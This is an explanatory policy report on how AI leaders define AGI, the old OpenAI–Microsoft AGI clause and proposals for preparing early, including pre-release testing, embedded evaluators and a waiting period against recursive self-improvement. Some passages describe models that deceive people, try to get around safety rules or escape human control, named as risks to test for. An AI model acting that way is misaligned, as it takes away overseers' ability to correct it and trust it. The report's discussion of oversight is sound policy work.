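Altman has questioned the term AGI for years while continuing to use it. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg it was "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI had devised a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Altman said each level had people who would call it AGI, and he hoped the scale would give a more specific idea of progress. That summer he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025).

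Altman went further on the Big Technology Podcast in late 2025, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said that nobody had defined AGI, and proposed that people agree it "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. This commits him to very little, because it is a proposal and not a factual claim. But Windows Central notes that in 2024 he had predicted AGI would arrive within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society. If people accepted his proposal, they would be agreeing that this forecast had come true without measuring whether it had.

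Altman suggested moving on to superintelligence, and his test for it is whether a system could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president, head of a major company or the scientist running a very large lab. Allowing the person AI's help makes the test much harder, because that help improves as AI does. A system passes only when it does better alone than a person working with AI, which means human judgement no longer improves the result. The test is clearer than OpenAI's definition of AGI, though the presidential version is unlikely to be tried.

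Days before Astra's launch in September 2026, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to a Guardian story summarised in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. The AI-written blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) gives a slightly longer version of the remark, in which he also called it "a very poorly defined term".

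If the term "AGI" has no meaning, neither does "AGI is near" or Altman's August forecast of an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. To defend both the forecast and the claim that the term is meaningless, he would have to say that the public uses it loosely while OpenAI uses it precisely. He would then need to give the precise meaning whenever he makes a forecast.

People who aren't selling AI make similar complaints about the term. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday that it is ill-defined and based on the false assumption that human intelligence is general. She thinks people have specific kinds of intelligence suited to their environments. If so, matching a human would not make a machine's intelligence general, and the usual definitions of AGI are mistaken.

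### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman took a different position from Altman at Astra's launch on 3 September. He made several claims about AGI that week, some much bolder than others.

He told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, as Fried reported. This is a forecast of what other people will say, and it can be checked by 2028 or 2029. Siegler quotes him as also saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". This is a weak claim, since a feeling can be reasonable and still mistaken, and an era has no definite starting point.

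Greg Brockman's boldest remark appears in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, then said, "I think we're there." If he had defined AGI, that claim could be tested immediately.

In an interview recorded before the announcement, Brockman told Thompson that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold for AGI "somewhere in there", meaning with the previous model, Astra or the next one. Researchers could test this by surveying people on what a system must do to count as AGI, then checking whether any of the three models meets most people's requirements. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that this "hasn't played out like that at all".

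OpenAI's charter sets a stricter test, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and by that standard the launch results Franzen reported are impressive but uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for Sol. These are large gains, but a model that fails more than a quarter of such tasks hasn't obviously overtaken people at most office work.

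Astra also scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems. Despite the test's name, this doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. The score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. Franzen notes that OpenAI's harness may differ from those of competing models. In August, the chipmaker Nvidia reported a perfect score on the public part of the test with an elaborate system built around a model.

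OpenAI's leaders have also differed on how much continuous learning matters. In August 2025 Altman named it as something GPT-5 still lacked on the way to AGI, according to Briefly's *It's missing something*. When Thompson suggested a year later that continuous learning might be what separates AGI from current models, Brockman called the method a detail. He said it mattered more whether a system could learn from its user and adapt, even by writing notes to itself. This is a fair standard, because an employee who relies on a notebook can still be good at the job. To meet it, a model with notes should improve at a particular job over several months about as much as a new employee would.

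Critics objected straight away. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected responses from Australian specialists. Siegler argued that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and doubted that people would ever look back on one moment when everything changed.

### The contract with Microsoft

A few years earlier, the same announcement might have started a legal dispute, because from 2019 OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, made Microsoft's rights depend on AGI not having arrived. Willison (2026) traces the wording through its revisions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The companies announced the later terms publicly (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026).

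| Date of terms | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, with no test attached | Microsoft's licence, which covered only "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an independent expert panel had verified | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and, until 2030 at the latest, its access to research methods |
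| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nothing; OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap |

The Information, a technology news site, found the $100 billion definition in documents OpenAI had given investors. The definition is easier to measure than anything in the charter, but it has little to do with intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow product, or build AGI and make no money from it.

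Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had arrived. It had an obvious interest in the decision, because AGI's arrival would let it keep more of its revenue and technology at Microsoft's expense. Six months later, the companies agreed that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that this ended the AGI clause.

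Brockman made his announcement a little over four months after that. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he mentioned that the contractual trigger was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The clause had given OpenAI's leaders a reason to be careful about declaring that AGI had arrived, but it did not stop Altman from speaking loosely, since he made his "whooshing by" remark while it was still in force. Predicting a year had no contractual effect, and the clause never applied to Hassabis or Amodei.

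### Why leave out the date?

Leaders who give no date cite uncertainty and the lack of an agreed definition. "Nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here," Hassabis wrote in July, adding that even the experts disagree. In December 2025, for example, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS", and Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder.

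The timing of AGI is uncertain, which is a reason to give a wide range and a probability. Someone who thinks AGI could come at any time between 2028 and 2045 can say so, and since 2011 Legg has given a probability that it will arrive by a particular year. Altman and Brockman have a point when they cite the lack of a definition, but a speaker can state one first. Hassabis defined AGI in his July essay and still gave no year.

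Other people infer less flattering reasons, one being that executives have learned to avoid dates that might embarrass them. The closest evidence is an August 2025 Fortune article describing technology leaders backing away from talk of AGI after a run of bold predictions. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had forecast AGI within three to five years that April, then urged Silicon Valley a few months later to stop fixating on superhuman AI. But his deadline was still years away, so he can't have been embarrassed by missing it. Nor did Fortune quote anyone who admitted to giving up dates to avoid embarrassment.

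Money is another suspected motive. OpenAI announced the AGI era while preparing for an IPO that could value it at $850 billion, according to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). That might explain why a company would want to say AGI had arrived, but it explains less well why a leader would leave out a year, since a confident near date could excite investors just as much.

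For Hassabis, the occasion may matter more than any of these reasons. He gave years when interviewers asked for them in June and October, but left them out of an essay proposing a new standards body for AI. An exact year might have distracted from the proposal and made it look foolish if the year passed without AGI. He hasn't given this as his reason, but it fits with his naming years both before and after the essay.

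## Why prepare before AGI arrives, if nobody knows when it will?

Company leaders who won't name a year for AGI still say that governments should start preparing for it now. Their case doesn't need a date. Put in order, it runs:

1. Laws, institutions and safety research take years to get working.
2. AI capability grows faster than governments can pass laws about it.
3. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause are permanent.
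4. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and may still disagree when it does.
5. Therefore, governments that wait for certainty will be too late.

The case for preparing early depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time is how long a law, institution or safeguard takes to start working after the decision to build it. Warning time is how far ahead of AGI's arrival people become sure that it is coming. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, waiting for certainty means starting too late. For example, if a testing agency takes three years to set up, and work on it begins only when everyone agrees that AGI is a year away, the agency will open two years late.

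### Who makes the argument

In his July essay, Hassabis reasoned that when nobody knows what will happen and the stakes are very high, the sensible strategy is "cautious optimism". He thinks people can solve the technical risks by taking enough time, but says the race between companies and countries now prevents that. He therefore wants society to use "this precious window before AGI arrives". In May he had said that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner and, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that society had only a few years left to prepare. The year before, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers made a narrower argument, that they couldn't put off working out how to keep such systems under control.

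Amodei stresses that AI develops faster than political institutions act. He compares these institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to powerful AI in the several years Congress can take to act. He also describes a political window. He thinks policymakers are unusually willing to act now that they can see AI's risks and the public has turned against leaving the industry alone. That willingness could fade long before AGI arrives, so a government that waits three years to start may no longer have the votes.

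The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, publishes essays about AGI and its effects on society. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, who leads research at Google. In the founding essay they say that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). They give no year. They say preparation should start now because society needs a broad debate before it can agree on what to do, according to passages Curi quotes in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026). That debate adds to the lead time, because a legislature can't write a law until enough people agree on its purpose. The directors expect contributors to disagree and to change their minds, and the institute tells readers not to take its essays as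 Google's official view.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two expectations about AI's speed. Some people expect it to spread like the printing press or the internet, slowly enough for ordinary policy to cope, while others expect superintelligence to develop and spread faster than any previous technology. OpenAI recommended building defences that would be useful in both cases and compared them to cybersecurity, where encryption, monitoring and emergency response teams, rather than any single policy or company, reduced the internet's risks to a level people could live with.

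At that time OpenAI wanted minimal extra regulation for AI about as capable as the models then available. By September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since Pachocki was writing about much stronger models. But they are only ten months apart, and many legislatures need longer than that to pass a bill.

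### How long does preparation take?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Congress created the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, in 1958, a little over two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people.

Governments can also move much faster. In 2025, California's legislature both introduced and passed SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to disclose their safety practices, though a broader bill had failed the year before. In March 2020, Congress passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

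Congress could act that quickly because it was mostly sending money through existing agencies and banks. A body that tests frontier models needs specialists, computing power and reliable tests, which a government can't get in two weeks, however much it spends. The first premise is therefore strong for new institutions and research, but weak for emergency payments.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI's benefits. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of, for example, some animal toxicity tests. Otherwise, companies with working simulations might still have to run unnecessary tests for years while regulators write their standards. This preparation requires few resources, doesn't restrict anyone, and would be useful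 even if AGI were decades away.

### Does AI move faster than law?

As evidence, Amodei says AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, something that cost $64,000 when legislators began drafting a law would cost $1 three years later. A law written on the assumption that only rich companies could afford a certain capability would be out of date before it took effect. The EU had a milder version of this problem when ChatGPT appeared during negotiations over the AI Act. The final text has rules for general-purpose models that the Commission's proposal lacked.

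More recent data from OpenAI suggest that research is speeding up. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025, and the rise correlates with use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But more experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI expects the work that AI can't automate to become the bottleneck.

Laws mostly deal with what AI does to people, and those effects can lag far behind capability. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, says that what AI agents can do is growing exponentially while the wider economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". Imas, Andrew Koh and Legg explain this by looking at organisations. They argue that an agent excellent at coding changes little by itself, and that large economic effects also require agents that can coordinate with one another.

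How much time a government has to prepare depends on the harm. Someone can use a model to break into computers on the day they get access to it, and Amodei treats the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, as proof that this danger has arrived. A company that wants to replace its accounts department has to reorganise first, which gives legislators longer to respond to job losses. But change that starts slowly can speed up. Imas and colleagues think the economy could change drastically once coordination passes a threshold, and that wages will probably show the effects before employment does. A government that watched only the unemployment rate might therefore notice late.

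### Permanent harms

After the Grand Canyon collision, Congress could study what had gone wrong and reorganise air traffic control. The deaths could not be undone, but the damage was limited, and later passengers benefited from what investigators learned. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for harms of this kind.

Waiting for a disaster before acting is a bad policy if the first one could be so large that nobody can apply what it taught them. Amodei's examples include biological weapons that threaten millions of people and a government that uses AI for surveillance and repression so effective that its citizens can never remove it. He thinks current models resemble aircraft, and that later ones may be closer to nuclear material. A less dramatic example is a developer publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't retrieve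 the copies.

Preparation can also do permanent harm. If a badly designed rule delays a cure by two years, repealing it won't help the patients who died in that time. So the third premise supports acting early, but it also favours measures that a government can reverse.

### Will anyone know in time?

Disagreement among experts shows that the date of AGI's arrival is uncertain, but it is weak evidence that AGI is near, because the wide range of possible dates includes late ones as well as early ones. Hassabis's reasoning depends only on the chance of early arrival being too large to ignore. Whether that chance justifies a particular measure depends on the measure's drawbacks.

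Some evidence already supports the second half of the fourth premise, that disagreement may last until AGI arrives. Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era in September 2026, and within two weeks Legg responded that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, according to Constantin. If two people this well informed can't agree about a model that already exists, a government that waits for agreement may get no warning.

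Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may come as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Such a society could grow gradually as companies connected more agents, with no single launch date to predict.

The argument leaves out an option between acting now and waiting for certainty, which is for governments to respond to partial evidence as it appears. A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only when models reach a measured level of ability in, for example, designing pathogens. That would get the slow work of legislating done in advance and delay the law's burdens until there was a reason for them. This would require a reliable test, which also takes time to develop.

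### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, and waiting for better evidence would delay the start by three years. The safeguard would be ready in year two if work began now, or in year five if it began after the wait. Starting now helps only if AGI arrives between years two and five, because the safeguard would be unfinished either way before then and finished either way afterward.

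Suppose also that AGI would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared society and that the safeguard would prevent a fifth of it, or 20 units. Then:

gain from starting now = P(AGI arrives between years two and five) × 20

The table applies this to three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Before year two | Years two to five | Later or never | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10 |
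| D | 5% | 10% | 85% | 2 |
| E | 70% | 20% | 10% | 4 |

Starting now is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the extra cost of starting now instead of in three years. If that cost is 1 unit, C and D should both start now, even though C thinks AGI in that window is five times as likely as D does. If the cost is 3 units, C should start now and D should wait. The break-even probability is the cost divided by 20, or 5 per cent for a cost of 1 and 15 per cent for a cost of 3.

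People therefore don't need to agree on a date before they adopt cheap measures. For expensive ones, they need to agree roughly on how likely AGI is to arrive in the years when the measure would make a difference. Comparing their medians can mislead them about this. The medians of forecasters A and B in the first section are 13 years apart. Counting from the end of 2026, years two to five run from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031. A gives AGI about a 26 per cent chance of arriving in that period and B about 10 per cent, so their gains from a safeguard are about 5 and 2 respectively. Both would start any safeguard that costs less than 2 and delay any that costs more than 5, so they would disagree only about those in between.

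E expects AGI soonest but gains less than half as much as C, because E thinks the safeguard will probably be late whatever anyone does. E therefore has reason to look for something faster. Suppose a measure takes six months to prepare and prevents 10 units of damage, half as much as the safeguard. Starting it now rather than in three years helps if AGI arrives between six months and three and a half years from now. If E puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, the expected gain is 7 units, compared with 4 for the safeguard. Very short timelines thus favour steps such as emergency plans and tighter security at the companies over new agencies.

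OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by different reasoning. If superintelligence arrived too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, it argued, ordinary regulation probably couldn't do much either. It expected to have to work directly with the executive branches of several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. This conclusion is a problem for anyone who cites very short timelines as a reason to pass laws. It also suits a company that would rather not face many new laws, though it may still be correct.

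The size of the damage matters as much as the dates. If unpreparedness caused 1,000 units of damage instead of 100, D's gain would be 20, and even a safeguard that cost 15 would be worth starting. By this reasoning, large enough stakes can justify almost anything, so the estimate that needs the most scrutiny is the share of the damage a measure would prevent, which the leaders seldom give.

### Early rules may be the wrong rules

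The example assumes that a safeguard built now works as well as one built later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it might not. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded from this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, that people should make decisions that are easy to correct instead of trying to predict a technology's effects.

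Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic didn't push for strict rules in 2023 and 2024. The company suspected that AI might eventually help someone make biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own. It didn't know what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the most serious dangers.

He has seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company committed to a list of requirements for future models, he says, minor items probably took up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, but a legislature would need years to change a law.

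Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Companies would disclose their tests and report serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules. These laws are a sensible answer to the dilemma because they produce information while the technology is still easy to change. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, including mandatory testing. But he didn't want to adopt the harsher measures that later models might require until there was evidence for them.

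The strategy had a drawback, though. In the same essay, Amodei worries that the steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. The second premise predicts such a delay, and this one followed a period in which Anthropic had recommended holding back. Amodei could reply that a bad law passed in 2024 would have left governments even further behind, since they would have had to repeal it first, but nobody can check whether it would have.

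Hassabis put the objection more strongly in October 2026, when he told the Wall Street Journal that regulating something people don't yet fully understand is a mistake, because the rules will almost certainly be wrong and wrong rules do more harm than none (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026). Days earlier, he had called for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026).

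These remarks are hard to reconcile with his July essay, which asked for urgent action and proposed a standards body whose tests could become compulsory. They fit together best if "regulation" in the remarks means fixed rules. McDowell reported that he told his Stanford audience in June he wanted "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up, and the standards body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. But Hassabis also says that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. If so, understanding won't catch up unless progress slows, and a rule against regulating what people don't understand would postpone regulation indefinitely.

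Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, gives more ordinary examples of premature rules in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He criticises bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and money to collect data on whether the law works. Both recommendations follow Collingridge's advice. A sunset clause also limits the damage if AGI turns out to be far off, because the law expires without a vote to repeal it.

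Suppose the early safeguard in the worked example has a 50 per cent chance of targeting the wrong risk, in which case it prevents nothing and does 2 units of harm. C's expected gain falls from 10 to 5, and subtracting the expected harm of 1 leaves 4. D's falls from 2 to 1, and the same expected harm reduces it to zero. A high risk of error is therefore a good reason for D to wait, but C should still start unless the safeguard costs more than 4.

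Some well-informed outsiders think delay is the greater danger. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about Google DeepMind, argued in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) for regulating AI as soon as possible.

### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a single arrival that society has to be ready for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own obstacles. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is liable for errors. On this view, even a sudden advance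 in the laboratory would reach most of the economy slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare by building resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb shocks whatever their source, through measures such as incident reporting and stronger cyber defences. They oppose trying to prevent disaster by restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They think this would concentrate power and make society depend on a few systems, so that one failure could do more damage.

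This exposes a gap in the worked example, where a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary wastes only its cost. Suppose a restriction gains 20 units if AGI arrives between years two and five, but does 4 units of harm otherwise. Suppose also that a resilience measure gains only 10 units in that window, but gains 2 otherwise because it also helps against ordinary hackers and accidents. The expected results, before costs, are:

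| Forecaster | Restriction | Resilience measure |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |
| D | 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |

C prefers the restriction and D thinks it would do harm, but both gain from resilience, so OpenAI and its critics can recommend similar defences while disagreeing about superintelligence. Their agreement doesn't mean resilience is enough. If C is right, choosing resilience as a compromise gives up 2 units of expected benefit, and the loss would be much larger for a permanent harm that no society could absorb.

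The "normal technology" view is most persuasive about jobs and productivity, where Imas also sees little change so far. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because criminals can start using AI without the approvals a hospital needs. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, but many organisations install repairs slowly, so the obstacles that delay AI's other benefits also delay its protection.

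Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, partly on how feasible they are and whether they would still make sense in different scenarios. Another research paper with the same title covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures, in scenarios ranging from a mild shock to an economy that needs almost no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose earnings fall below a set level.

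Such a tax suits an unknown date because the payments rise automatically when earnings fall, so nobody has to declare that AGI has arrived. But it isn't cheap, because the government would start paying low earners immediately, and voters would have to want that for its own sake. The paper's ranking comes from an automated evaluation by several AI agents, so it is only as reliable as their judgement of policy.

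### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

Some critics object that talk of future AGI distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or making biased decisions about who gets a job or a loan. A Nature editorial made this objection in 2023, after company leaders had signed public warnings about extinction. The objection has some merit because legislators and regulators have limited time. Frazier, on the other side of the debate, also assumes their time is limited, and welcomes Amodei's view that legislators give too much attention to how much water AI uses.

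Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge that warnings about future AI distract from its present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion just after people read the headlines, so they can't show whether a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence drops a hearing on biased hiring software.

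Some safeguards crowd out work on present harms more than others. Incident reporting and better cyber defences help with present harms as well as future ones, while research on controlling superintelligence does much less for someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm. The worked example can count the present harm that goes unprevented as part of a safeguard's cost. If a safeguard takes 1 unit to build, and the officials who build it could otherwise have prevented 2 units of present harm, its total cost is 3. At that cost, C should still build the safeguard, but D should assign the officials to the present harm instead.

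## What do they ask for, and what has been done?

Hassabis and Amodei have made more detailed requests than other company leaders. Both want outsiders to test frontier models before the public can use them, but they disagree about who should run the tests and how soon to make them compulsory. In June 2026 Amodei asked for tests before release, and by November he also wanted the law to limit how companies use their own models.

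### Hassabis's standards body

In his July essay, Hassabis proposed a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's money, which would have to cover top researchers and large-scale tests. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants independent members to hold a majority on its board. The process would run as follows:

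1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for them. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safety rules. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
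4. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US.

At first the companies would help write the tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The rules would cover foreign models and models with public weights, but not weaker models from universities and start-ups.

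The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that or on what evidence, or what would happen to a company that refused. As long as taking part is voluntary, a slowdown would need every company's consent.

The plan also calls for checking models only before release, but a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. If AI that does AI research brings AGI soon, as Amodei expects, the most important use of a new model could come before the check.

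### Amodei's aviation model

In June, Amodei called for compulsory tests from the start for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires airliners to pass safety tests before they carry passengers and can ground them later. The AI tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

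Amodei's threshold gives earlier notice than Hassabis's because a company knows before training begins how much computing power it will use, but can run a benchmark only once there is a model to test. However, as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed computing threshold would increasingly miss dangerous models.

A government agency or government-licensed private organisations would do the testing. The government would then decide whether to block a release, or reverse one that has already happened. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

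Governments can already act arbitrarily without such a law. In June, according to Axios, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

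Amodei's June essay also proposes helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, with measures that become more expensive as the damage grows. Governments would begin by collecting better data on job losses. They would then pay to slow those losses through training grants, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance. With wage insurance, someone who lost an $80,000 job and took one at $60,000 might receive the missing $20,000, which would make it easier to accept the new job and start again in another field.

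If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would move to long-term income support, such as a universal basic income, and pay for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He doesn't say how large or lasting the fall in demand would have to be. Without a threshold, legislators could still be arguing about whether the fall was permanent when people needed the money.

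He also wants limits on how governments use AI, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

### From testing to pacing

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They were concerned that nobody would be able to arrange a slowdown if one became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

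Amodei went further in September and asked companies to start slowing down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on safety research. His plan has three steps, which they could take in any order:

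- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

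The evaluators matter for the other two steps because a company has little reason to slow down if its rivals can secretly carry on. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and by the end of November it had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

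An earlier visit by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows what outsiders can learn from such access. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers quantified the acceleration that Amodei had reported. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They thought help from AI explained much of the speedup.

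### A law to slow AI research by AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require frontier companies to have embedded evaluators and to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally. Testing a model only before release would miss risks from those earlier stages.

The most unusual measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company would not be allowed to use the model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

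He also considered two broader ways to slow progress. A government could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers blocking, Johnson reported, because a company that makes its model safer can then proceed sooner. But someone has to judge whether the model is safe enough, and the science of assessing these risks is immature. A cap requires less judgement, but it slows careful and careless companies equally.

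| | Hassabis, July | Amodei, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a benchmark threshold | Those above a computing-power threshold | Those at or near the frontier |
| Who tests | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A government agency or licensed private testers | The same, plus evaluators inside each company |
| When | Up to 30 days before release | Before release | From the start of training or internal use |
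| Power over a model that fails | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Government can block or reverse its release | Government can block its release, training or internal use |
| Means of slowing progress | A coordinated slowdown if necessary | None beyond blocking releases | A 60–90 day wait, and capability thresholds |

Amodei suggested that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the US Commerce Department, could decide when a pause was necessary. Despite its name, the centre deals with AI in general. An executive order in September required the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

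CAISSI is far from ready for that job. Before it could order a pause that companies and courts respected, it would need a new law, many more specialists and more independence. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The White House had also asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's demand for protection against political favouritism.

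### What Anthropic did

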